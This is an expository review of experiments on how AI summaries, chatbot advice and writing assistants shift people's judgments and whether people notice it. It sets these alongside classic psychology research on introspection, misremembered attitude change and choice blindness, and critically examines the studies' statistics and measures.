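Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied the short AI-written summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. They asked 278 people to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, followed by an AI summary and four customer reviews in either order. After reading each of the three, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers edited each summary by hand into a positive and a negative version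 about the same features. The reviews were real Amazon reviews, either all with high star ratings or all with low ones.

The summaries moved ratings by about 0.6 points toward the view they expressed, and negative summaries had a stronger effect than positive ones. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a summary moved people's feelings about a product by roughly 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, and by roughly 0.4 when they read it afterwards. Reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants sided more with the reviews.

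After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. They put the reviews first by a wide margin, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues then checked these rankings against the ratings. In about two thirds of cases, the source a participant ranked higher had also changed her ratings more. In 27.8% of all cases, the participant ranked the reviews higher although the summary had changed her purchase ratings more, while the opposite error occurred in only 4.8%. For ratings of feelings about the product, the figures were 28.3% and 5.5%.

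The paper gives no raw counts. If the percentages cover all 1,112 evaluations (278 people times four products), the summary's influence on purchase ratings exceeded its rank about 309 times and fell short of it about 53 times. The percentages may cover fewer evaluations, because Wang and colleagues do not explain how they treated ties. Ties must have been common, since between 22% and 60% of ratings did not change, depending on the source and whether it agreed with the other source.

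The overall figures also appear to contain an error. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, and Wang and colleagues write that it had the larger influence in about 27% to 28%. But the 27% to 28% covers only the cases in which participants missed the summary's larger influence. Adding the cases in which they correctly ranked the summary higher (15.6% − 4.8% = 10.8%) gives about 38%, which widens the gap, unless many of those cases were ties.

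The rankings don't show whether people were wrong about themselves, because participants ranked how helpful the information was, not how much it influenced them. Suppose a participant reads a glowing summary and raises her rating of a camera from 3 to 5. The reviews that follow are just as positive and can't raise her rating further, but they reassure her, so she ranks them as most helpful. By the researchers' measure, the summary influenced her more and she failed to recognize it. She may well know that the summary mostly decided her rating and still have good reasons to find the reviews more helpful. Wang and colleagues describe participants as influenced by information they said they discounted, "without recognizing it", but a ranking of helpfulness is not enough to show this.

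The measure of influence also rests on changes of a point or two in one person's rating, and some of those changes would happen if she answered the same question twice. The researchers acknowledge that they had not planned this analysis in advance. The effect of the summaries on ratings is much better supported than the claim that people failed to notice it.

Because of the order effect, they suggest that a shop could place the summary below some of the reviews, or flag when the two disagree. They doubt that making users more skeptical of AI would help, because their participants were already skeptical. Instead, they suggest showing people afterwards which source influenced them.

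### Influence that people reported

People's own accounts of the AI's influence were closer to the truth in an investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues, in which 240 participants ranked three stocks before and after an AI argued for an assigned ranking. For each stock, from an unnamed pharmaceutical company, participants saw real market data and a written case for and against it. The researchers assigned the AI, GPT-5.4, each of the six possible rankings in turn, regardless of what participants had chosen, so it agreed with some people and contradicted others by chance.

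They were mainly interested in personalization. For half of the participants, the AI connected its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their occupation, age, income and values, which they had given in a questionnaire. For the other half it did not. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. (The researchers separately varied whether the AI matched its tone to the participant's personality, which had no reliable effect on rankings.)

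After the conversation, 42 of the 120 people who had heard the general arguments changed their ranking (35.0%), compared with 71 of the 120 who had heard the personal ones (59.2%). The researchers measured the distance between each person's ranking and the AI's as the total number of places the three stocks would have to shift for the two to match, from 0 (identical) to 4. Participants began 2.65 places away on average. They moved closer by an average of 0.98 places after general arguments and 1.48 after personal ones. If people had reshuffled their rankings at random, these average changes would have been near zero, because the AI's ranking had nothing to do with theirs. Only one of the 240 participants ended up further from the AI's ranking than they began.

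Participants who heard the personal arguments also said the AI had influenced them more. Rahman and colleagues measured this with three statements about whether the AI had affected the final decision and the ranking. The self-reports thus moved in the same direction as the behavior, as one would expect if people have some insight into their own change of mind.

Participants who had heard personal arguments did not rate the AI higher on seven other measures: the quality of its answers, the correctness of its ranking, its intelligence, its likeability, its trustworthiness (measured in two ways), and how likely they were to use it again. With 120 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting differences of about 0.37 standard deviations, so it may have missed smaller ones. None of these measures was about influence, so a designer who measured only satisfaction and trust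 would have had no sign that one version of the AI was changing many more rankings than the other.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings moved toward the AI's favorite and away from its least favorite by about 27 points in total, with or without personal arguments. So the personal arguments changed how people ranked the stocks, but apparently not how strongly they leaned toward the AI's choice. Confidence in the ranking rose after the conversation in every group, including those in which most people changed nothing.

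The AI also had instructions to remind participants occasionally that the decision was theirs. Rahman and colleagues included these reminders because earlier research links them to less resistance. Every group received them, so the experiment can't show what effect they had. A designer might add such reminders to preserve users' judgment, but here they were part of a persuasive script, after which 47% of people changed their ranking.

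*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes a fifth experiment, which used a finer scale to measure beliefs. Its 304 participants each judged 24 statements. Half were factual claims, such as one about where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, and half were opinions from a Reddit discussion board. Participants set a slider between 0 and 100 to show how much they believed or agreed with a statement, and could not choose the midpoint. They then read an AI response and set the slider again, with their first answer still marked on it. For each statement, they then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI had influenced their decision.

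On factual claims, the AI was always right, and the share of participants' answers that agreed with it rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On opinions, the researchers had the AI support the participant's first view half the time and oppose it the other half, and agreement with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. If participants had switched sides at random on their second answer, agreement would have stayed at 50%, so the AI must account for the rise.

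Wu and colleagues varied how much detail the AI's responses gave (one fact and one source, or several of each) and how certain they sounded (hedged, neutral or very certain). They expected more detail and more certainty to increase both belief change and reported influence. Detailed responses did change beliefs more, but the largest changes overall came from detailed responses phrased neutrally. Very confident responses strengthened or weakened beliefs but were less likely to make people change sides.

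Some participants in this experiment were also wrong about which side the AI had taken, an obstacle to accurate reports that is separate from self-knowledge. Participants moved away from the AI's actual position in 19.3% of cases, but away from the position they believed it had taken in only 12.2%. So more than a third of the apparent moves against the AI came from people who had misread it, and people who are mistaken about what the AI argued can hardly give a correct account of how it affected them.

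### Why some reports came closer than others

The four experiments in the table can be used to compare reported and measured influence, although they differ in what people were asked and what they could see when they answered.

| Experiment | What participants reported | Sight of their earlier answers | How the AI made its case | Report against measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krügel and colleagues | Whether they would have judged the same without the advice | They gave none | Open argument for one side | Most denied an influence that clearly shifted the groups |
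| Glickman and Sharot | How far each algorithm influenced their responses | Each estimate as they made it, but no comparison with their early ones | Numbers only | Higher for the accurate algorithm than for the biased one, despite similar measured effects |
| Wang and colleagues | Which source was most helpful | They rated each product three times | A summary of what customers think | Ranked the AI summary above the reviews less often than it moved them more |
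| Rahman and colleagues | How far the AI affected their final ranking | First ranking on screen beside the AI's | Open argument over several turns | Higher in the groups whose rankings changed more |

The wording of the questions explains a good part of the differences. Helpfulness is different from influence, so the mismatch that Wang and colleagues found is the easiest to explain away. The trolley experiment's question is more demanding because it asks what the person would have thought without the advice, but it still misses a lot. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 21.0% of answers switched to the AI's side, while 37.7% moved toward the AI without switching, because people became either surer of a view the AI shared or less sure of one it opposed. Nobody re-rated the statements without an AI response, so some of this movement is probably ordinary variation in people's answers. Still,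 most of the movement toward the AI left people on the same side as before. Those people could truthfully say that they would have made the same judgment without the AI, even if it had changed how firmly they held that judgment.

Ratings of how much the AI influenced someone can pick up such changes, but a 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular number of places moved in a ranking of stocks. The investment experiment therefore shows that groups who changed their rankings more also reported more influence, but not whether either group reported enough. The trolley experiment could show that people underestimated the AI's influence because it compared two sets of judgments in the same units.

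Seeing one's first answer probably helps as well. If the screen shows that a participant originally ranked Company B highest, and she is now about to rank Company A highest, she does not need to remember or imagine what she thought before. She only has to decide what caused the change. Participants in the trolley experiment had never given a first answer, so they had nothing to compare their judgment with.

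In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, fifty people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They then saw the judgment of an AI with a strong tendency to answer "more sad" and could change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and they must have known it, because each change took a click. But the answers they gave before seeing the AI's judgment also drifted. They called 49.9% of the sets sad when working alone and 61.4% in the last block with the AI. They would have had to keep a tally to notice this shift, because it wasn't visible in any single answer.

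Participants' beliefs about the adviser also affected their answers in that task. When they saw other people's judgments, they gave way in 31.8% of disagreements if they thought the judgments came from an AI, compared with 11.3% if they knew the judgments came from people. In the trolley experiments, by contrast, the AI label made little difference, perhaps because people think computers have an advantage in averaging faces but not in ethics.

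Open argument should make influence easier to notice, but it isn't enough on its own. The investment experiment fits the idea, since the AI announced its ranking in the first message and defended it to the end. ChatGPT also argued openly about the trolley problem, yet four in five participants still said they would have judged the same without it. Open argument may not be what helped the investors either, because they also noticed the personalization. Their average rating of how far the advice seemed tailored to their situation rose from 3.4 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Someone whose job and income come up in every message might conclude that the AI must have influenced her, without noticing any change in her own reasoning. Her reported influence would then rise along with the measured shift, but it would rise just as much if the personal details had not changed any rankings.

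## When can a report of independence be shown to be wrong?

Four in five participants in the trolley experiment said they would have made the same judgment without the advice, although the advice had moved the groups' average judgments far apart. Most of them could still be right, because a group's average can move a long way when only a minority of its members change their answers. Researchers can show that some of these reports are wrong if the shift is too large to come only from the people who admitted to being influenced. They can also ask a question whose true answers must have the same average in every randomly assigned group, and check whether the groups' answers differ.

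### How many people must have changed their answer

Suppose researchers give an AI's advice to a randomly chosen group and no advice to another. A share $t$ of the advised group and a share $c$ of the control group answer yes to a question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so $c$ also estimates the share of the advised group that would have said yes without the AI.

Some of the advised people would have said yes in either case, and they count equally in $t$ and $c$. The difference therefore depends only on people whose answer the AI changed. If $g$ is the share who said yes only because of the AI, and $l$ is the share who would have said yes if the AI had not put them off, then

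$t - c = g - l$.

The share of the advised group who answered differently because of the AI is $g + l$. Neither number can be negative, so this share is at least as large as the difference between $g$ and $l$, which is $|t - c|$.

In the 2023 co-writing experiment, 45% of people whose assistant favored social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. At least 10% of the assisted writers therefore gave a different answer because of the assistant. The true share could be as high as 80%, if none of the people who said yes with the assistant would have said yes alone. The 10% is an estimate, and with about 500 people in each group, the real gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 16 points.

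Jakesch and colleagues found that about 34% of the writers who shared the assistant's view, and about 20% of those who did not, said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. The 10% who shifted could all be among them. Everyone else could have been right to report no influence, so these figures do not show that the majority's denials were wrong. Counting alone could show that only if more people had shifted than reported being influenced.

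The shift in the trolley experiment was much larger. A follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), reports that in the original experiment 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger off the bridge when ChatGPT advised it and 25% when it advised against it. When the advice came from a "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%.

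Everyone in that experiment received advice, so the share who would have approved on their own is unknown. Whatever it is, the shares of people whom ChatGPT's advice changed in the two groups must add up to at least 38%, the gap between the groups. If 20% of each group admitted that they would have judged differently, the two shares add up to 40%, which is just enough to explain that gap but can't explain the moral advisor's gap of 55 points. However, the 80% who denied any change is an average over both dilemmas and both sources, and people who read the moral advisor's text about the bridge probably acknowledged more influence than the others did, so counting doesn't settle the matter here either.

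### What people think they would have judged alone

Krügel and colleagues applied a stricter test. They worked out from each participant's answer how she thought she would have judged without the advice. If these accounts are accurate, about the same share of each group should say they would have approved alone.

In this invented example, 40 of every 100 people would approve of the sacrifice if they had no advice. Advice for or against it changes the minds of 20.

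| Per 100 participants | Advised to sacrifice | Advised not to sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Approve after reading the advice | 60 | 20 |
| Say they would have judged differently without it | 20 | 20 |
| Would have approved alone, by their own account, if those 20 are the people whom the advice changed | 40 | 40 |
| Would have approved alone, by their own account, if those 20 are half approvers and half disapprovers | 60 | 20 |

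In both versions, 80% say they would have judged the same without the advice. In the first version they are all correct, and the groups' accounts of what they would have thought alone agree exactly. In the second, the accounts differ as much as the judgments do, so many people must be wrong about what they would have thought. We can therefore distinguish the two cases by comparing the groups' accounts, but not from the 80% figure alone.

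The result of the trolley experiment was close to the second version. When ChatGPT gave the advice, the gap between the groups' accounts was not detectably smaller than the gap between their actual judgments.

The size of the gap also gives a minimum number of mistaken people. Suppose the groups' accounts in the bridge dilemma were still 38 points apart. The share who would truly have approved alone is the same for both groups, so the shares of wrong accounts in the two groups must add up to at least 38%, an average of at least 19% per group. That minimum is far below the 80% of participants who denied any influence, and the test can't identify which participants were wrong.

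Even if the groups agreed, both could be wrong in the same way. For example, 70% of each group might think they would have approved without advice, when only 40% of people who get no advice approve. The trolley experiment had no group without advice, so it could not have revealed this kind of error.

In *Asking About Attitude Change* (2021), the political scientists Graham and Coppock used a design that can show a report of independence to be wrong. They showed a piece of information to a randomly chosen group of people and asked both that group and the rest for their opinions. They then asked each group to imagine the other situation and answer again. This makes it possible to compare what informed people guess they would think without the information with what uninformed people actually think.

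One example involved Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator from Minnesota who was accused of sexual harassment. Among Republicans, the accusation lowered support for him by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, but their guesses implied a loss of only 1.07. Among Democrats, it had almost no effect (0.02 points), but their guesses implied a loss of 0.49. So the Republicans missed about half of the accusation's effect on them, while the Democrats made the opposite mistake and reported an effect that the experiment did not find.

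Graham and Coppock made 40 such comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and treating Democrats and Republicans separately. People's guesses differed detectably from the real answers in 12. The other 28 are weak evidence of accuracy. Eight of the ten pieces of information came from a survey of only 417 people, split among several versions of the questions, so moderate errors could easily have gone unnoticed.

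People did worse when the researchers asked whether the information had made them more or less supportive. Their answers pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 cases, compared with 3 of 20 for the guesses. Graham and Coppock argue that many people answer a question about change by stating their current opinion. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, for instance, 29% of voters in a poll said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Most of them probably meant that they supported him anyway.

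Whether the co-writing assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" is a question about change of this kind. People who agreed with the assistant may have endorsed that statement partly because they liked what the assistant wrote, which could help explain why 34% of them endorsed it, compared with 20% of the others. Asking for people's opinions first reduces this problem. In Graham and Coppock's experiments, doing so reduced the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points, and Jakesch and colleagues also asked for opinions first.

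### What people remember believing

Jakesch and colleagues collected writers' recollections of their starting opinions as a rough measure of those opinions, but the recollections can also be checked for accuracy. The groups should have had the same average opinion before anyone started writing, so accurate recollections should also have been the same on average. Instead, the assistant had shifted them by 14% of a standard deviation.

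The favorable assistant shifted current opinions by 22% of a standard deviation and the critical one by 19%. If people had reported their current opinion as their old one, their recollections would have shifted just as much. Jakesch and colleagues mention the 14% shift in recollections only in passing and don't specify which groups it compares. Recollections moved about two thirds as far as opinions if the 14% compares assisted writers with the control group, and about one third as far if it compares the two assisted groups, whose opinions were about 41% of a standard deviation apart. Either way, people seem to have remembered only part of the change.

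This evidence is weaker than that from the trolley experiment. With about 500 people in each group, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 0.14 standard deviations roughly one time in forty, and the researchers did not set out to test recollections.

Someone's memory of her earlier opinion also doesn't show what she would have concluded without the AI. A writer who started out in favor of social media might have turned against it just by writing about it for five minutes, with or without an assistant. But researchers can check recollections one person at a time. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded opinions weeks before their second co-writing experiment in 2026. Researchers who do this can later ask people what they used to think and compare the answers. A mismatch would show that a particular person's memory was wrong, but no experiment can show that she would have judged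 differently without the AI.

### Who is left in the comparison

All of these tests need groups that differ only by chance, and the trolley experiment may not have kept them that way. Only 767 of 1,851 participants passed its late checks on who had given the advice and what it was, and these checks may have removed more of the people who disagreed with the advice.

This kind of selection could produce the whole result even if the advice had no effect. Suppose that 43% of people approve of pushing the stranger regardless of the advice, and that 57% of those whose judgment matches the advice pass the checks, compared with 25% of the others. About 41% of participants would then pass overall, as in the experiment. Among them, 63% of those advised to push the stranger would approve, compared with 25% of those advised against it, the same percentages that Krügel and colleagues found for ChatGPT.

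In this scenario, every participant would truthfully say that she would have made the same judgment without the advice. The groups' accounts would still differ by 38 points, and the test would wrongly show that people had misjudged themselves.

Selection seems unlikely to explain everything. For selection alone to produce the moral advisor's 55-point gap, people who agreed with the advice would have to be about three and a half times as likely to pass as people who disagreed. That would be a large difference on a question about a short text that people had read minutes earlier. But a smaller difference in the same direction would still make both the shift and the mismatch look larger than they are.

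The 2025 follow-up by Krügel and colleagues doesn't resolve this. It again found large differences in the bridge dilemma (70% against 27% with ChatGPT's arguments, and 75% against 18% with a moral advisor's), but it kept only people who passed the same two checks. Of the 1,269 who passed, 681 had read advice to push the stranger and 588 had read advice not to. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each, a difference in group size this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so passing probably depended on which advice people read.

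If people remember advice better when they agree with it, the difference should have gone the other way, because most people disapprove of pushing the stranger. Perhaps advice to push a man off a bridge is more memorable. Whatever the reason, the people who remained in the two groups may have differed by more than chance.

Researchers could avoid the problem by analyzing all 1,851 people, grouped by the advice they read. Inattentive participants would make the shift look smaller, but the comparison would be fair. Checking attention before the task is also safe, because the advice can't affect who passes. Jakesch and colleagues excluded the 8% who failed a check before they started writing. Another 6% dropped out before finishing, which could matter in principle, though much less than losing 59%.

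A similar mistake is to look only at people who deny being influenced and ask whether their judgments differ between groups. In the first version of the invented example above, everyone reports correctly whether the advice influenced her. Of the 80 people who deny influence in the group advised to sacrifice, 40 approve, or 50%. Of the 80 in the other group, only 20 approve, or 25%. A researcher comparing them might conclude that the advice had influenced the deniers without their noticing, although it influenced none of them. The percentages differ because the advice changed which people were among the deniers, since those it persuaded admitted it.

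### Answering to look consistent

Just after participants in the trolley experiment made a moral judgment, the researchers asked whether they would have made the same one without the advice. Saying no would have meant admitting that a chatbot's advice had determined whether they approved of killing someone. Some may have known that the advice swayed them but preferred not to say so.

If that happened, their reports would still be false, so the test would correctly rule them out as evidence of independence. But it would no longer show that people were unaware of the influence.

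Saying that the advice swayed other people isn't embarrassing, yet 67% of participants thought that the others would have judged the same without it, compared with 80% who thought so of themselves. The difference may partly reflect a wish to look good, but most participants seem to have sincerely believed that the advice made little difference. This isn't conclusive, because people may base their guesses about others on what they have just said about themselves.

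### How good were the questions?

Psychologists have argued for decades about when a person's failure to report an influence shows that she was unaware of it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reviewed research in which people seemed to make decisions for reasons they didn't know about, and found little convincing evidence for unconscious influence. They blame inadequate measures of awareness for much of the confusion, and set out four criteria for good ones:

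- Reliability: factors that don't affect the behavior, such as a wish to please the researchers or to look good, should not affect the answer.
- Relevance: the question should concern only information that matters to the behavior.
- Immediacy: researchers should ask during the behavior, if this doesn't alter it, or as soon afterwards as possible.
- Sensitivity: people should answer under the best conditions for remembering, for example with the same cues in front of them as when they acted.

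The questions in the co-writing and trolley experiments meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Question | Reliability | Relevance | Immediacy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant inspire or change your thinking and argument? (Jakesch and colleagues) | Doubtful: people may be saying whether they liked its suggestions | Poor: covers inspiration as well as change, and the post as well as the opinion | Fair: after the post and the opinion survey | Poor: depends on memory of many short suggestions |
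| Would you have made the same judgment without the advice? (Krügel and colleagues) | Doubtful: people may want to look consistent | Good: concerns the judgment itself | Good: minutes after the judgment | Poor: people had no earlier judgment to recall |
| What did you believe before taking part? (Jakesch and colleagues) | Doubtful: people may want to look consistent | Fair: concerns an earlier opinion, but not what changed it | Fair: at the end of a short study | Poor: people had no earlier answer to look at |

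The trolley question does best, mainly because it is about the judgment the researchers measured. None of the three does well on sensitivity. Jakesch and colleagues had good reason not to ask for opinions beforehand, but this meant writers had only their memory to rely on.

Relevance raises a harder problem. Newell and Shanks distinguish the information that triggers a decision at the time from the earlier events that put it in the person's mind. In their example, a mother tells her child that spinach is a good source of iron. Years later, the child orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, but she has forgotten why she believes it. She can still explain her choice, so Newell and Shanks think it would be wrong to say that something unconscious influenced it.

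Newell and Shanks make the same point about an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the far right, gave its quality as the reason, and denied that its position had mattered. Newell and Shanks suggest that people looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, position affected only the order in which they compared the pairs, and quality really was their reason.

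A writer who says that social media is good for society because it keeps families in touch may be in a similar position. The assistant may have suggested the point, but the point itself convinced her. She can be fully aware of her reasons and deny that the assistant influenced her, and by Newell and Shanks's standards her denial would not be evidence of an unconscious influence.

But causal independence also depends on earlier causes. If the assistant had suggested a point about bullying, she might have reached the opposite conclusion for reasons she understood equally well. So she can explain her opinion accurately and still be wrong that she would have held it anyway. The hypothetical question in the trolley experiment tests this second kind of claim, so Newell and Shanks's doubts about unconscious influence do not undermine the result, though their criteria show where the question could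 have been better.

The trolley follow-up also suggests that AI advice can sway people without an argument. Krügel and colleagues gave some participants ChatGPT's recommendation without its reasons, and 77% of those advised to push the stranger approved of doing so, compared with 23% of those advised against it. The gap was about as large as when the advice included reasons. ChatGPT gave these participants no argument that they could later mistake for their own, so any reasons they had for their judgment must have come from somewhere else.

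Some psychologists thought that Newell and Shanks went too far. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody had established an "intelligent cognitive unconscious", but worried that readers would conclude that unconscious influences do not exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) noted that these studies look for a mismatch between how people use information and how they say they use it. A poor question can create a false mismatch or hide a real one. So the weaknesses in the table make it uncertain whether participants noticed the AI's influence, but they are not evidence that participants did.

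The interviews for *Reactive Writers* came closest to meeting the sensitivity criterion, because the researchers replayed each writing session while asking about it. One participant who had felt no pressure from the assistant acknowledged after seeing the replay that their position had changed.

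## Why do people miss the change in their own view?

That participant noticed the change only because the interviewers replayed the whole writing session. People normally have no such record. To report whether an AI influenced them, they have to remember what they thought before and work out what caused any change, and they can get either step wrong. Psychologists have studied both mistakes since the 1970s, mostly in experiments where the influence came from other people, shop displays or printed texts. So most explanations of why people overlook an AI's influence come from this older work.

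### Guessing which causes are plausible

People can usually say why they like a colleague or bought a coat. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no access to the process that turns information into a judgment. In their view, people instead consider what usually causes judgments of that kind and report whatever seems plausible, so their reports are accurate only when common beliefs about the causes are.

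In one experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Students who had memorized "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, memorizing the pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they gave reasons such as that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box.

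When the researchers asked directly whether the word pairs had played a part, about a third of participants said they probably had. But these answers were a poor guide to how many people the pairs had influenced. For some words, nobody reported an influence, and for others, more than twice as many people reported one as had probably been influenced.

Some of the students who mentioned their mother's detergent may have been right, because about half of those who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge the influences they studied were often necessary but not sufficient, so participants could correctly say something else mattered more. They also accept that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. Shoppers in their stocking experiment gave the interviewer a worried look when asked whether the stockings' position had affected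 their choice.

Embarrassment can't explain why people also make the opposite mistake and report an influence that didn't occur. Ninety students watched a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. They blamed the noise because it was a plausible reason for disliking a film.

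Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the idea more directly. Women read the file of a fictional applicant for a crisis counselor job. The researchers varied five facts: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee during her interview, had been in a serious car accident, and would be meeting the reader. The women rated her on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

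| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports and the measured effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Readers knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the outsiders guessed just as well, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports were nearly useless, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who has only heard the situation described.

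These results are weaker than they look because each correlation rests on only five pairs of numbers, one for each fact about the applicant. With so few, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91, though three low values in a row are stronger evidence than one. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalyzed the applicant experiment, they found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a way that no evidence could refute, and recommended asking when people have such access.

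In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) objected to the comparison with outsiders because subjects and outsiders who give the same answers may have reached them in different ways. For example, a man who has just hit his thumb with a hammer and a bystander will agree about why he is swearing, but only the bystander had to infer it.

More recently, the philosophy paper *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that skeptics about introspection confuse a mental process with its causes. On this view, the stocking experiment shows that shoppers didn't know what caused their choice, not that they were wrong about the process of choosing. This is a reasonable defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an AI influenced her, because that is a question about causes.

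Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report an influence accurately if it is easy to notice, seems a plausible cause, and has few plausible rivals. They expect people to overlook the influence of the order in which they encountered things, of events that did not happen, and of causes that seem too small for their effects. Much of a writing assistant's influence takes these forms. It suggests one idea before the writer has thought of others, and leaves some ideas out. A few words of gray text also seem too minor to change someone's opinion of social media. An AI that keeps mentioning the user's job, as in the investment experiment, is much easier to recognize as an influence.

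The trolley experiment fits Nisbett and Wilson's account less well, because the advice was easy to notice and most participants still denied that it had changed their judgment. Perhaps they didn't consider a stranger's or a chatbot's opinion a plausible cause of a moral conviction. But if researchers decide what counts as plausible only after seeing the data, the theory can fit any result, as Smith and Miller complained. Researchers could test it more fairly by describing the experiment to people who had not taken part and asking how much the advice would sway them. The account would gain support if participants' reports were no more accurate than these guesses. More accurate reports would suggest that participants had some insight into their own change of mind.

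### Remembering the old view as the new one

People who misremember their earlier opinion may not realize that it has changed. In a 1970 experiment, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own views, a task that tends to shift people's opinions toward what they have written. They then asked the students what they thought now and what they had thought a week earlier, when the researchers had first recorded their opinions. The control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. According to Nisbett and Wilson's account, the essay writers had changed their views substantially but said they had thought the same all along.

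George Goethals and Richard Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, found an even larger error. They asked high school students about 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they brought together groups of three students who were all for busing or all against it. A fourth student, secretly working with the researchers, argued persistently for the other side.

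The students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it turned against it. The researchers then asked them to recall their original answers and reminded them that the answers could be checked. Students in a control group recalled theirs accurately. But those who had originally supported busing remembered, on average, having opposed it, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or had supported what they already thought.

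The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct their earlier attitudes in two steps. They start with their current view, then ask whether it is the kind of view that would have changed. If they believe their views on busing are stable, they will conclude that they have always held their current one.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested whether reading alone produces the same error. Early in the semester, they asked students how strongly they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. For their first experiment, they chose 128 students with fairly firm answers, 72 who thought spanking was effective and 56 who thought it wasn't. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read about 1,900 words of one-sided, research-based argument for or against spanking. The students then reported their current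 belief and tried to recall their earlier one.

Students who read a text that contradicted their belief were more likely to change it, and students' memories of their earlier beliefs were biased toward their current ones. Those who read an opposing text remembered their earlier beliefs less accurately. The amount their beliefs had changed explained this, while how carefully they had read the text and how well they understood it made no difference.

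Students chosen for their firm answers will tend to give milder ones the next time, even if nobody tries to persuade them. This could make both their current beliefs and their recollections seem to have drifted toward the middle. But it would affect readers of both texts equally, so it can't explain why memories were worse among those who read the opposing one.

Wolfe and Williams worry that people who believe their views are fixed will be less willing to engage with opposing evidence, as Jarrett (2017) reports for the British Psychological Society. With an opinionated AI, the opposite danger seems at least as likely, because someone who thinks her views don't change has little reason to check which way an assistant leans.

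There is some evidence that people make this error with AI too. In the 2023 co-writing experiment, the assistant shifted what people remembered believing. That shift was far smaller than among the students who discussed busing, but the assistant had also changed opinions much less.

In the trolley experiment, participants had no earlier judgment to misremember. But when asked what they would have thought without the advice, they may have done something similar, starting from their present judgment and seeing no reason it would have been different.

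If memory is the main problem, people should report changes in their views more accurately when they can see their earlier answers, as the investors could. They can still credit any change to their own reflection, though.

### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also give sincere reasons for a view they never held. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. But in three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

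Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Those who missed a switch explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Some gave reasons that applied only to the wrong photograph, such as the woman's earrings. The researchers call this choice blindness.

The effect appears with moral opinions as well as with trivial preferences between strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies. After people had answered, the survey reversed the meaning of two statements but left their ratings in place. The researchers then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently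 for the opposite of what they had just said.

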